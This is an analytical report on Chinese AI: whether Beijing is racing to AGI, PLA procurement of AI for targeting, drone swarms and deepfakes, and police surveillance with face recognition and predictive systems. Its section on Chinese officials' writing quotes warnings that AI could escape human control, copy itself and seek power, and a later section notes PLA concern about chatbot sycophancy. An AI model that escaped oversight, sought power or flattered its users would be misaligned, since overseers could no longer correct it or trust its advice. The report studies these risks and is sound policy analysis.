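Many of them expect AGI to need a body. In Zhang's version, engineers first build a model that understands language, images and the physical world, then give it hands and feet. The system predicts what will happen in the world, acts on the prediction, and uses the results as a training signal to modify its own model. Wu's reason for wanting this is that a model trained only on existing data can learn only from what people have already expressed.

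The theory suits China because it favours a country with many factories and robots and makes a shortage of chips less important. Qian suspects that the shortage helped make the theory popular. American laboratories put more hope in software that writes better software, and Sam Altman aims to have AI in 2028 that can build its own successor without human help. Robots have to gather much of their experience in real time, so AI would improve more slowly under the Chinese approach. If Beijing decided to race to AGI, its programme might look more like an enormous robotics project than a copy of OpenAI.

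But Chinese laboratories are also automating AI research through software. Qian's best example is the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute, which in 2025 described a system that records how AI agents use tools and uses those records in training. It also found more than 100 new designs for neural networks in two days. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers consider purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Neither called this recursive self-improvement, the usual American term, and the Shanghai institute presented its work as a contribution to AI+ targets. So analysts who count references to AGI in Chinese speeches and plans may miss much of the relevant research.

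### Whether Americans invented the race

The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote him with approval. They think some of these actors probably believe the story, while others may be exaggerating. They compare the technology industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups that had privileged information and stood to gain from a harder line exaggerated a foreign threat.

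The history of American policy gives this some support. According to Transformer, which draws on WIRED's reporting, a handful of people did the key work on the 2022 chip controls. One was Jason Matheny, who had earlier researched existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) at Oxford. So some of the Americans who shaped China policy had been thinking about extremely powerful AI for years.

The statements by Liang and Wu do not refute Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim, because a company can want AGI without its government seeking world domination. Nor would the claim, if true, show that China is content to stay behind. A panel convened by the Federation of American Scientists took a similar position in January 2026. According to the Federation's *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026), participants thought American strategy has to take account of China but warned against describing the competition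 as a simple or symmetric race.

Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considers four interpretations of Chinese behaviour and concludes that China's approach is a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's, and it may never do so.

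Stokes therefore largely agrees with Rendall and colleagues about what China is doing now, and Qian's description of Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" is close to both views. "AGI-pilled" is slang for being convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything. Analysts disagree more about what would make Beijing commit to building superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race could push China into one. The American policy analyst Dean Ball worries that China will eventually grasp the stakes anyway, and that a late start would make China more dangerous because latecomers have to do more to catch up.

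If Rendall's group is right, the United States can do much to keep China out of a race. Stokes recommends that Washington rehearse how it might stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. If Beijing learned of such preparations, they would give strong evidence to any Chinese official who wanted to start racing. But if Ball is right, American restraint would not help for long, because improvements in AI would persuade Beijing to race anyway.

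### What Chinese officials write about the danger

Chinese regulators have been writing about AI escaping human control since at least September 2024, when they said in a national AI safety framework that they could not rule out AI that would obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. In the 2025 version, they added a sudden leap in intelligence to this scenario, according to NDTV's *How China Is Tackling The Threat Of AI Escaping Human Control*. In a third version, released in September 2026, they warned that AI is showing a self-accelerating trend that could take it beyond human control, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). Xi said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control".

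Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026) appeared on November 16 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

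The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. In the same paragraph, Qing Yuan discusses deepfakes, AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems, and military algorithms that could escalate a conflict by mistake. Qing Yuan proposes shared technical standards, red lines and emergency systems, and suggests that countries build trust by starting with easy subjects such as disaster relief and public health. The essay criticizes unilateral export controls and does not propose slowing AI development. Some Chinese readers take the term for "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, and the essay may express the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Still, *Qiushi*'s website repeated the warning on November 27, so it was probably deliberate.

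Chinese officials and state media have been hostile to American proposals for a slowdown. When the heads of several American AI companies called for one in September, China Daily described it as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and the foreign ministry spoke of "fearmongering". CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that policymakers in Beijing mostly regard AI as a powerful technology that standards, regulation and state oversight can control. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they can feel the risks that worry Americans.

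These texts do not show whether China is racing to build superintelligence. A government that believes in an intelligence explosion has reason to fear one, but also reason to want the first to happen in its own country. The *Qiushi* essay is evidence that at least someone close to the Party leadership has thought about superintelligence.

### What a secret race would look like

A Chinese government secretly racing to build superintelligence first would say much the same in public as one that was not racing, so its public statements are not evidence either way. Actions that would seriously set back a racing government are more informative.

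The best evidence of this kind is that Beijing restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 chip to protect its own chip industry. A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years would want every powerful chip it could get. But Beijing might have restricted imports even while racing if it feared depending on American hardware or expected the race to last ten years. The restriction is therefore strong evidence that China isn't in a short race to superintelligence, but much weaker evidence that it isn't in a long one.

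The openness of Chinese AI research is weaker evidence that China is not racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues observe that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Chinese laboratories still publish the weights of strong models, which a racing state would probably forbid. But a hidden project could run alongside the public ones and use their discoveries.

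Travel restrictions are some evidence that China is secretly trying to build superintelligence. According to Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report* (2026), founders, researchers and executives at private AI companies now need the authorities' permission to leave the country. A state running a secret programme would want such a rule, but so would one that only feared losing talent and trade secrets, and China already restricts travel by government officials and people it considers sensitive.

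Could China hide the computing itself? Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips averaged 40% of that speed over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the same run would need

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 145,000 chips

Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips in one recent year, so China could probably hide one run of this size, even with weaker chips. A race to superintelligence would take far more computing power, including enough for thousands of experiments and to run large numbers of AI systems as researchers. The government would have to take chips from companies that are already turning customers away, and their engineers would notice. Current evidence therefore makes a secret crash programme on the scale of the largest American projects very unlikely, but cannot rule out a smaller one.

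Taken alone, the same test would give much more reason to suspect the United States than China of racing to build superintelligence. American companies keep their best models closed, hold some back from the public, own most of the world's traceable AI compute and openly plan to automate their own research. But the US government has no central programme either.

Stokes warns that the arrival of AGI may not be a single event and that outsiders may not be able to observe it, and advises the United States to track the inputs to AGI as well as the performance of frontier models. It is feasible to track chips, power stations and the movements of well-known scientists, but much harder to see how a laboratory uses its chips. From outside, a data centre running AI agents that design the next model looks like one running agents that write software for customers, and at MiniMax some of the same agents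 may be doing both.

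## What the Chinese military buys and fields

The PLA has posted requests online for thousands of AI products and services, because it wants bids from companies that have never worked for it. Some of the requests are surprisingly frank about subjects such as deepfakes and tracking submarines. They are for fairly narrow tools, a long way from superintelligence. The requests are some of the best open evidence on whether China is turning AI into military power, but they show much more about what the PLA wants than about what its units can do.

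### Intelligentized warfare

PLA writers divide military modernization into three overlapping stages. Mechanization supplies tanks, ships and aircraft, informatization links them through networks and sensors, and intelligentization builds AI into sensing, command and weapons. To sink a ship, a mechanized force needs a missile and someone who can see the target. An informatized force can use a satellite to send the launcher the ship's position. In an intelligentized force, software would find the ship in the satellite image, check it against radar data and suggest which launcher should fire.

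*Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) credits a 2020 textbook from China's National Defense University with making this the dominant idea in PLA doctrine. The PLA hopes to paralyse an enemy by striking the communications, sensors and command posts its forces depend on, and it wants AI to help find those weak points. According to Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026), Xi Jinping told the Politburo in July 2026 that the armed forces should make more use of unmanned intelligent technologies and "gradually establish an intelligent military system". The word "gradually" suggests that he does not think the PLA has one yet.

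China's state arms companies have struggled to develop the necessary technology, so the PLA increasingly looks to commercial firms. The policy of military-civil fusion is meant to draw civilian companies and universities into defence work. Its predecessor dates from 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged arms factories to make civilian goods to help the economy. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi made it a central part of his defence policy.

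Chinese officials now use the term less often in public but have kept the goal, which they call an "integrated national strategic system". According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Xi returned to it in the same July speech and told ministries and local governments to give the armed forces strong support.

### Doctrine, tenders, contracts and fielded systems

Claims about Chinese military AI draw on four kinds of evidence, and each one leaves something open.

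| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | What officers think future wars will require | Whether anyone has ordered the equipment |
| Tender | That a unit wants a product | Whether any supplier can make it |
| Contract | That a supplier has agreed to provide it | Whether it arrived and works |
| Fielded system | That a unit has it and uses it | How it would perform against a capable enemy |

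News coverage often overstates weak evidence. The columnist Bill Gertz, in *China shifting military forces to advanced drone warfare(Ⅰ)*, writes that China's military is developing the ability to kill enemy generals with drones. His source is a 30-page study of political work in unmanned warfare that two PLA officers wrote in 2025. But in the passage Gertz quotes, the officers predict that China's *adversaries* will use drones to attack generals and scientists. The study is evidence that some PLA officers fear such attacks and perhaps have considered carrying them out, but it does not show that China has a programme to do so.

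### What the PLA asks for

The most detailed study of PLA tenders, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is *China's Military AI Wish List* by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026). They used keywords and an OpenAI model to find more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They then read a large share of them by hand, looking mainly at command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting. They left most requests for robots, autonomous vehicles and chips for later studies.

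The study defines AI-related requests broadly. It includes virtual-reality platforms and data storage as well as language models, and some requests for products that might not use AI. It also does not count how many requests served each purpose, because many were too vague to classify. The study can therefore show where requests clustered, but not how the PLA divides its money.

**Ships and submarines.** Many PLA requests concern finding vessels at sea. American submarines are harder to detect than Chinese ones and could play a large part in a war over Taiwan. The PLA is first trying to learn the sea's normal conditions, using AI to predict temperature and map salinity and background noise. Other software would then pick out unusual sounds in sonar data and combine them with readings from other sensors. Some of this data would also help fishing fleets and weather forecasters, but the CSET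 researchers assume a military purpose because the PLA is the buyer.

**Satellites.** The PLA has asked for algorithms to work out a satellite's orbit and orientation and to predict what equipment it carries. These could help China attack satellites or protect its own. The evidence is weaker than for ships, because the requests are short and the Chinese word for "target" can also mean any object that a sensor detects. Some of the algorithms may be ordinary orbital calculations that don't use AI.

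**Drone swarms.** The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarises a *Foreign Affairs* article by the same researchers, who found that the PLA is developing swarms of drones that could identify and track targets and coordinate attacks on them independently. In one request, the PLA asked for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. It has also asked for communications that keep working when an enemy jams them, which such a swarm needs.

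**Decision support** systems collect information, forecast events and suggest what a commander might do. Some of the systems the PLA wants would search news and social media for signs of unrest or political tension abroad, while others would match reports from several sources to a target's location. If Chinese commanders came to rely on the forecasts, an adversary could mislead them by flooding social media with false information, and they might also misread a genuine diplomatic signal.

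**Deepfakes.** One request describes a "fake sample library" built from video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages. Users could search it, replace faces and heads in videos, and generate new scenes with sound. Another unit wanted four models for detecting deepfakes and three sets of test data. The PLA calls this kind of work "cognitive domain operations", which means influencing what an adversary's soldiers, leaders and public believe.

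Most of these requests had small budgets, and many gave the supplier only three to six months. Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA is running cheap experiments and expects many of them to fail. They found no requests for major weapons systems. Many tenders exclude companies less than three years old, even though the PLA is looking for new ideas. However, the PLA has asked for models from DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023.

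### What it has contracts for

CSET has also studied which suppliers win contracts. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) analysed 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024. It found 1,560 winning organisations, of which 338 won at least twice when subsidiaries' contracts were credited to their parent companies.

An earlier CSET study found 343 AI contracts in a sample of more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020, or about one in 190. The two studies covered different periods and used different methods, so the later total, which is eight times as large, does not show that the PLA buys eight times as much AI. In the newer data, which allow a fairer comparison, the PLA published 1,039 award notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20%. (McFaul and colleagues give 16%, which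 does not match their counts.) The value of the contracts rose by 12.5%.

State companies and institutes with military ties still make up 11 of the top 15 contract winners. China Electronics Technology Group, a state defence company, won the most contracts of any state-owned firm. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 repeat winners are companies that report no state ownership. Together they won 764 contracts, more than either the state companies or the research institutions, although only about three each on average.

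Civilian firms supply the PLA, which is the aim of military-civil fusion, but it is unclear how much of this the policy caused. Some of the companies may have state ties they do not mention on their websites. Most of these private suppliers are not under American sanctions, which makes it harder for Washington to keep useful technology from the PLA by restricting a few large arms companies.

The 2,090 notices that give a price add up to $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 per contract. China's military budget is several hundred billion dollars a year, and even at $300 billion, the contracts would come to less than 0.1% of two years' spending. The PLA must spend far more on AI, since the sample leaves out all classified purchases and probably many public ones, so the notices are better evidence of how widely it is experimenting than of how much it spends.

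The procurement records also cannot show whether a supplier delivered a product or whether it worked. The PLA may publish more than one notice for a single purchase and may not announce who won, so we can't conclude from 2,857 awards and 9,000 requests that about a third of the projects went ahead. Outsiders would struggle to check the details, because the requests are no longer online and CSET does not cite individual documents.

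### DeepSeek and other commercial models

PLA units have asked for some of the language models that Chinese companies and consumers use. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes several notices cited in a report by two committees of the US House of Representatives. In October 2024 the PLA wanted models from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) for an office network. In January 2026 it sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. In July it specified DeepSeek for a training facility where personnel would practise cyberattacks.

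The two committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. Yet in January the chairman of one of them, the House Select Committee on China, had described DeepSeek as "now integrated" into PLA systems. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* similarly goes too far in calling the PLA's requests for such models evidence of active adoption, since a request shows only that someone wanted the model.

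A lack of contracts would be weak evidence that the PLA isn't using DeepSeek, because any unit with suitable computers can download its open models without one. Someone in the PLA has probably done so. They may be using the models to summarise office documents or to recommend targets, which would matter far more, but we can't tell from public evidence which use is more common.

Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reports that Chinese military researchers have also used OpenAI and Anthropic models to train AI systems for defence. This practice, known as distillation, gives the PLA a way to benefit from models that American companies do not sell to it.

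The American lead of several months in frontier models is therefore a poor guide to most of the uses in these tenders. A program that recognises submarines needs good sonar recordings much more than a better language model. Models that anyone can download can easily do translation and office work. Frontier models could matter more for planning a campaign or coordinating thousands of drones, where AI would have to handle long and unfamiliar problems. Probasco and colleagues warn that having the best models will not by itself put the US military ahead of the PLA in using AI.

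### What units actually have

There is much less evidence that the PLA has fielded AI than that it wants AI. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, it displayed unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets. The parade showed that China can build the vehicles, but not whether their software works. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the Pentagon's December 2025 report on China lists unmanned systems, intelligence analysis and decision-making among the military uses of AI in which Beijing kept investing during 2024, but investment is not evidence of how many units have working systems.

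Demonstrations are slightly better evidence. In July 2025 the state arms company Norinco staged a large live-fire display of drones and counter-drone weapons in Inner Mongolia, according to Morris and Gao (2025). But Norinco also sells the weapons, and it could choose the weather, the targets and the distance. Nobody was trying to jam its radios or shoot at its operators.

Laboratory results need similar caution. In one small trial, a Chinese university's system reportedly made decisions faster than five officers. Five people are too few to represent the PLA's officer corps, and a computer can decide faster than a human and still choose badly. A more convincing test would set many commanders, with and without the system, against opponents free to surprise them.

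PLA officers and soldiers already train with AI that simulates battlefields and models how an enemy might behave, according to The Decoder. This is the clearest claim that the PLA is actually using AI. The simulations are useful, but they can only be as realistic as the information about the enemy they are built on.

### What slows the PLA down

Chinese leaders want AI partly because they do not trust their officers. Probasco and colleagues think decision-support systems appeal to them as a way to make up for a weak and inexperienced officer corps. But the PLA's own newspaper increasingly publishes articles stating that a human commander must have the final say. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles for phrases about AI and command and found that the number stating this rose from 45 in 2018 to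 153 in 2025.

Lim believes this counts against the idea that the PLA will substitute AI for commanders. But the newspaper's coverage of AI also grew, from 967 articles to 2,513, so the share that included statements about human authority rose only from about 5% to 6%. Those statements also allow for AI to have a large influence on decisions. A commander may keep the formal right to decide and still approve nearly everything the software recommends, especially if he has little experience of his own to judge it by.

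Xi has removed many of the PLA's most experienced commanders. *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) counts 36 generals and lieutenant generals whom he has officially purged since 2022. Another 65 have disappeared from view or missed important meetings and may also have been purged. Together these officers account for about half of the PLA's senior leadership positions. By August 2026, the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, had shrunk from its usual seven members to just Xi and a career discipline inspector, according to Lim.

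Daily operations have continued, but large exercises have been disrupted. In 2024 the PLA needed three or four days to begin a major exercise around Taiwan after an event that angered Beijing. In 2025 it took 19 days on one occasion and 12 on another. The number of exercises with Russia fell from 14 to six, none of them complex exercises involving several services. This is a bad sign for intelligentized warfare, which depends on the services sharing data and acting together. Still, Joel Wuthnow argues in War on the Rocks that the disruption will probably be temporary and that new commanders will be firmly in place by the late 2020s.

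The purges could also damage the information that AI relies on. An officer who has seen his superiors disappear has good reason to exaggerate his unit's readiness, and a decision-support system that uses his report will then overestimate it. The Central Military Commission issued rules at the end of 2025 against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results", so it knows that units do this. *PLA Daily* often discusses bad data and false reporting, but Lim found no article connecting the pressure of the purges to the quality of military AI. Writers may see the connection but be unable to print it, since it would imply criticism of Xi.

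The PLA press has, however, warned about AI sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. This would add to an existing problem in the PLA, where subordinates already do the same with their superiors.

This problem mostly affects systems that use reports from people. A program that looks for ships in satellite images does not depend on honest readiness reports from officers, so Chinese AI will probably be more reliable at finding targets than at advising whether to start a war. Even for targeting, the PLA lacks some of the data it needs, such as the electromagnetic signatures of foreign radars and weapons.

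The PLA also has little recent combat experience to learn from. The Institute for the Study of War (2026) relays a report in The Economist that PLA soldiers have trained in drone and urban warfare at a Russian military complex near Volgograd. The account comes from anonymous sources who know of European intelligence reports. If the account is correct, the PLA is trying to learn from Russia's war in Ukraine, but training with veterans does not give it its own evidence of what works in combat.

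Party control may slow the PLA further. Gertz, in *China shifting military forces to advanced drone warfare(Ⅱ)*, quotes an analyst who thinks political oversight and ethical reviews could leave Chinese drone units behind American ones, whose commanders might let their systems act more independently. This is a prediction, and a government under attack could drop the reviews. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, find that many PLA decision-makers now expect serious difficulties in integrating AI, which might also create weaknesses an enemy could exploit.

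Xi's July speech suggests that he shares some of these worries. Along with more unmanned technology, he called for rigorous testing under combat conditions, closer supervision of major projects and a continued fight against corruption. But he also demanded greater political loyalty, and an officer who wants to appear loyal may be reluctant to report that an expensive system has failed its tests.

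### How the US military compares

The United States has similar ambitions and more experience of using AI in war. American forces used it for planning in the 2026 Iran war, whereas the PLA has not fought a major war since 1979. Operations also produce the kind of data the PLA lacks, such as which targets the software missed and which warnings were false. But Iran is a much weaker opponent than China, and the experience may not carry over to a war in which both sides can attack satellites and jam communications.

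The two armed forces want many of the same tools. The Maven Smart System, from the American company Palantir, helps US commanders plan and manage their forces, and the Pentagon's Replicator programme is one of several American efforts that resemble the PLA's. The PLA's plans extend further into politics. Its requests include systems to identify foreign populations' views, predict unrest and manipulate adversaries' beliefs, while American decision-support projects tend to concentrate on military operations.

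The US military can draw on more computing power and technical talent than China's, but it has been slow to buy new technology. Washington also damaged the military's access to the best models by labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a decision the CSET researchers criticise. They expect the United States and China to keep responding to each other's advances, with neither holding a technological advantage for long. Their forecast assumes that each country can see and copy enough of what the other is doing, which is harder with a drone's software than with a drone shown at a parade.

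## AI in Chinese surveillance, and its export

There is much better evidence that China's police use AI than that its army does. Local governments and police forces have openly bought surveillance technology for years, and ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) drew on some 76,000 procurement notices they published between 2004 and May 2020. Little of this technology needs a frontier model, so the American lead of several months in such models hardly matters. It is less clear whether AI can predict unrest, as its sellers promise, or how much it strengthens the government.

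### How the system works

Chinese police use many separate systems, but the usual sequence has five steps.

1. Cameras film streets, stations and building entrances, and phones reveal where their owners go. People must also show a national ID to buy anything from a SIM card to a ticket for a comedy show, so ordinary purchases leave records under real names.
2. Software recognises faces and number plates. To recognise a face, it converts the image into a list of numbers and looks for a close match among the faces on file.
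3. A database joins the match to other records about the same person, such as phone numbers and train journeys.
4. The software compares the combined record with a watch list or a set of rules, and sends an alert if something fits. More ambitious systems estimate how likely a person is to cause trouble.
5. An officer decides whether to ignore the alert, visit the person or make an arrest.

Suppose a police watch list includes a woman who keeps complaining to Beijing about her local officials. She uses her ID to buy a train ticket to Beijing, which triggers an alert. A camera at the station then recognises her face, and officers stop her before she boards. The camera is the most visible part of this system, but the police knew to look for her only because she bought the ticket.

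A security researcher known as NetAskari accidentally found an example of such joined records on an unsecured police dashboard made for Zhangjiakou, a city near Beijing. The dashboard showed the researcher's own passport photo, phone number and high-speed rail seats, according to Chinascope's *China's Shadow Net*. It was a demonstration, not yet fully connected to live data, but its records were real.

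### What newer AI adds

The camera network that China built in the 2010s was best at finding people the police were already looking for. It sent footage to central data centres, and officers had to review much of it themselves (The Decoder, *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*). After a series of violent attacks in public places, the minister of public security told police forces in 2024 to upgrade their equipment and move towards predictive policing. For the Financial Times article *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI*, Olcott (2026) examined more than a dozen procurement documents and interviewed people in the industry to find out what the police were buying.

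Hikvision, China's largest maker of surveillance cameras, now lets an officer search footage by typing a description such as "a woman wearing a red hat". Its previous system could search automatically only if the officer already had a picture.

Other software detects behaviour and can send alerts about erratic driving, a growing crowd, someone entering a closed area, or someone lingering by a bridge who may be suicidal. Cameras from Dahua, another Chinese company, can alert police when somebody unfurls a banner, according to Radio Free Asia's *In China, AI cameras alert police when a banner is unfurled*. Police can therefore use the same kind of software to prevent suicides or protests, depending on the rules they give it.

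Much of this analysis now happens on a chip inside the camera. Hikvision buys those chips from a Shanghai company, according to one of Olcott's sources, so American controls on data-centre chips probably do little to stop it. The controls could do more to limit systems that predict the behaviour of whole populations. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026) describes one such system, outlined by the Chinese company Geedge, that would require enormous computing power.

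Language models could help the Chinese state monitor people whose languages few censors speak. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, found that the government is developing tools to analyse public opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean across text, audio and video, and is already testing some of them. The state is paying for this work because DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle these languages too poorly, and companies have little reason to improve them for so few customers. It also wants to use the tools on speakers of these languages in other countries.

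AI now does much of the online censorship too, deleting banned material within seconds. Chinese law requires platforms to censor their users, which has created a market for cheap censorship tools. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, three of China's largest technology companies, sell theirs to smaller ones. But Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for censors and concluded that companies still need people to make cultural and political judgements.

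The government applies similar rules to AI models. A 2025 national standard requires developers to reject any source of training data that is more than 5% "illegal or undesirable", and to test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. ASPI also gave Chinese models 200 politically sensitive images and found that the models censored pictures as well as text.

Beijing is also pushing courts to use AI to draft routine paperwork and to recommend judgments and sentences. If software both flags a suspect and suggests the sentence, a defence lawyer will have trouble finding out the reasons for either. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, paid for ASPI's study, and some of the study's evidence comes from tenders and company filings, which show intentions better than results.

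### What the police pay

In 2025 a New York Times reporter attended a conference in Beijing where technology companies pitched their products to senior police officers from all over China. Wang also found two contracts won by one of these companies, the state-owned SDIC Intelligence (*China's security state sells an AI dream*). The contracts appear below with the tenders reported by the Financial Times.

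| Buyer | Purchase | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Dongguan, a city in southern China | Profiles of phone users based on their movements, deliveries and contacts | $2 million |
| A county in south-western China | A platform that analyses where people go and when | $200,000 |
| Yaodu, a town in Sichuan | 175 cameras with software that detects abnormal behaviour | $132,000 |
| Districts in the 12 tenders that the Financial Times reviewed | Mostly AI functions added to existing systems | About $130,000 to $1.5 million each |

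These sums are small compared with the cost of the first generation of cameras, which analysts put at 300 billion yuan, or about $44 billion. China has roughly 2,800 counties and urban districts. If each spent 10 million yuan, the top of the range in the tenders, the total would be 28 billion yuan, less than a tenth of that. One of Olcott's sources expects spending to rise quickly. But the low prices also show that AI has made it cheap to get more out of cameras the government already owns.

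### Xinjiang

China's most intensive documented use of surveillance is in Xinjiang, the north-western region where the government has held large numbers of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, in internment camps. Police there use a predictive system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines biological, online and social data. *Hikvision's Links to Human Rights Abuses in East Turkistan*, by the Uyghur Human Rights Project, reports that police use Hikvision cameras and software to identify and target Uyghurs, and that the company's networks cover camps, schools and mosques.

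The Uyghur Human Rights Project campaigns for sanctions against Hikvision, but the company does not hide that it has worked in Xinjiang. In 2024 Hikvision announced that it was pulling out of five contracts there. A person who knew about the decision said the company was leaving because it had trouble getting paid.

Uyghurs face surveillance outside Xinjiang as well. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch told Radio Free Asia that they often cannot find a hotel that will take them and that police question them when they travel by train. Police purchasing data fit this account. The 2021 draft of *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues) found that police bought more face-recognition AI in places where Uyghurs made up a larger share of the population.

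### Whether the products do what their sellers promise

At the Beijing conference, one chief executive suggested his company's software could help police understand a person's state of mind from medical records, online shopping, smart appliances and dealings with neighbours. Vivian Wang could not tell how many of the products on show worked and how many were hype to win contracts.

Surveillance software needs good data, and the Chinese police have struggled to combine theirs. In 2017 they began a "smart policing" campaign to make the notoriously fragmented provincial police bureaus merge their records, according to NetAskari's *smart policing with chinese characters*. Nine years later, the Financial Times still listed fragmented software among the main weaknesses of Chinese surveillance.

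Money is another problem. New cameras can cost up to three times as much as old ones, and some local governments have paid late or not at all for systems they ordered. Some keep their old cameras and replace only the servers that collect the footage. Industry executives said that even this had saved police in Hangzhou a lot of time.

Searching old footage is much easier than predicting crime or protest. Suppose that 1,000 people in a city of ten million are about to join a protest. If software flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else, it will produce 900 correct alerts and about 100,000 false ones, so fewer than one in 100 of its alerts will be correct. Real software would probably do worse, because the police have few past protesters to train it on and people change how they organise.

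The police may never learn how inaccurate their prediction software is. *An Invisible Cage*, an older New York Times article, points out that if officers stop someone before a protest, nobody can check whether that person would have gone. A company can therefore sell a poor system for years without anyone proving that it fails.

A surveillance system that predicts badly can still be effective for repression. Alison Sile Chen-Zhao, who studies surveillance at the University of California San Diego, told Vivian Wang that such a system does not need to be very accurate, because people who think the state is watching them will be careful anyway. False alerts might even add to the fear, because people learn from them that doing nothing wrong does not protect them.

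### Whether police AI reduces protest

The best statistical evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), the final version of the same study, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. It examines whether AI helps the Chinese government control unrest, and whether the government's purchases in turn help AI companies innovate.

"AI-tocracy" uses a database of news reports to identify 9,267 episodes of unrest (protests, demands and threats) between 2014 and 2020. It also matches 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019 against a list of 7,837 Chinese face recognition companies, which yields 28,023 contracts with police and other public security bodies. One of these, from Heilongjiang province in 2018, was for a system that could recognise at least 30 million people.

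Police respond to unrest by buying more AI. When unrest in a prefecture (a city and its surrounding area) rose by one standard deviation, AI purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. This makes the AI's effect hard to measure. Because police buy most where they expect trouble, a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of protest.

Beraja and colleagues got around this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but which the police cannot control. From 18 weather measurements, combined with whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China on the same day, a statistical procedure selected the conditions that best predicted local unrest. They then tested whether those conditions had less effect in places where police already had more AI. Without the control variables, the model is

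unrest = a × weather + b × (weather × police AI) + c × police AI

where "weather" means how favourable the conditions are to unrest. They estimated a at 0.92 and b at −0.23. With an average amount of police AI, favourable weather of one standard deviation therefore goes with 0.92 standard deviations more unrest. With one standard deviation more AI than average, the effect falls to 0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69, a reduction of a quarter. Where police had bought large numbers of cameras as well as AI, the reduction was more than half. Cameras without AI made no difference.

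Further tests support the idea that police AI is responsible. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not significantly weaken the effect of the weather, so the result does not simply reflect well-run local governments that like new technology. Past unrest did not weaken the effect either, and the result held after accounting for police hiring.

Still, the random variation is in the weather, not in the purchases of AI. A police force that buys AI may also recruit more informants or threaten more activists, and this would not appear in the contracts. The main estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it is significant once the model controls for population. The estimate also depends on the method. The 2021 draft, which measured AI per head of population and used different weather variables, found that AI alone cut the effect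 by half.

In ordinary weather, the study found more unrest in places with a lot of both AI and cameras, perhaps because police had bought the equipment in expectation of trouble. It therefore does not show that places with more AI have less unrest overall. The database also counts only the protests that journalists hear about. If surveillance makes witnesses afraid to talk to reporters, some of the apparent fall in protests is due to fewer of them being reported.

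The evidence that police contracts help companies is stronger. A company that won its first police contract after a period of local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 48.6%. Around half of the extra products were for commercial customers. These companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. They had not been growing unusually fast before the contracts, and they did better than companies that won contracts from other public bodies in places with similar levels of unrest.

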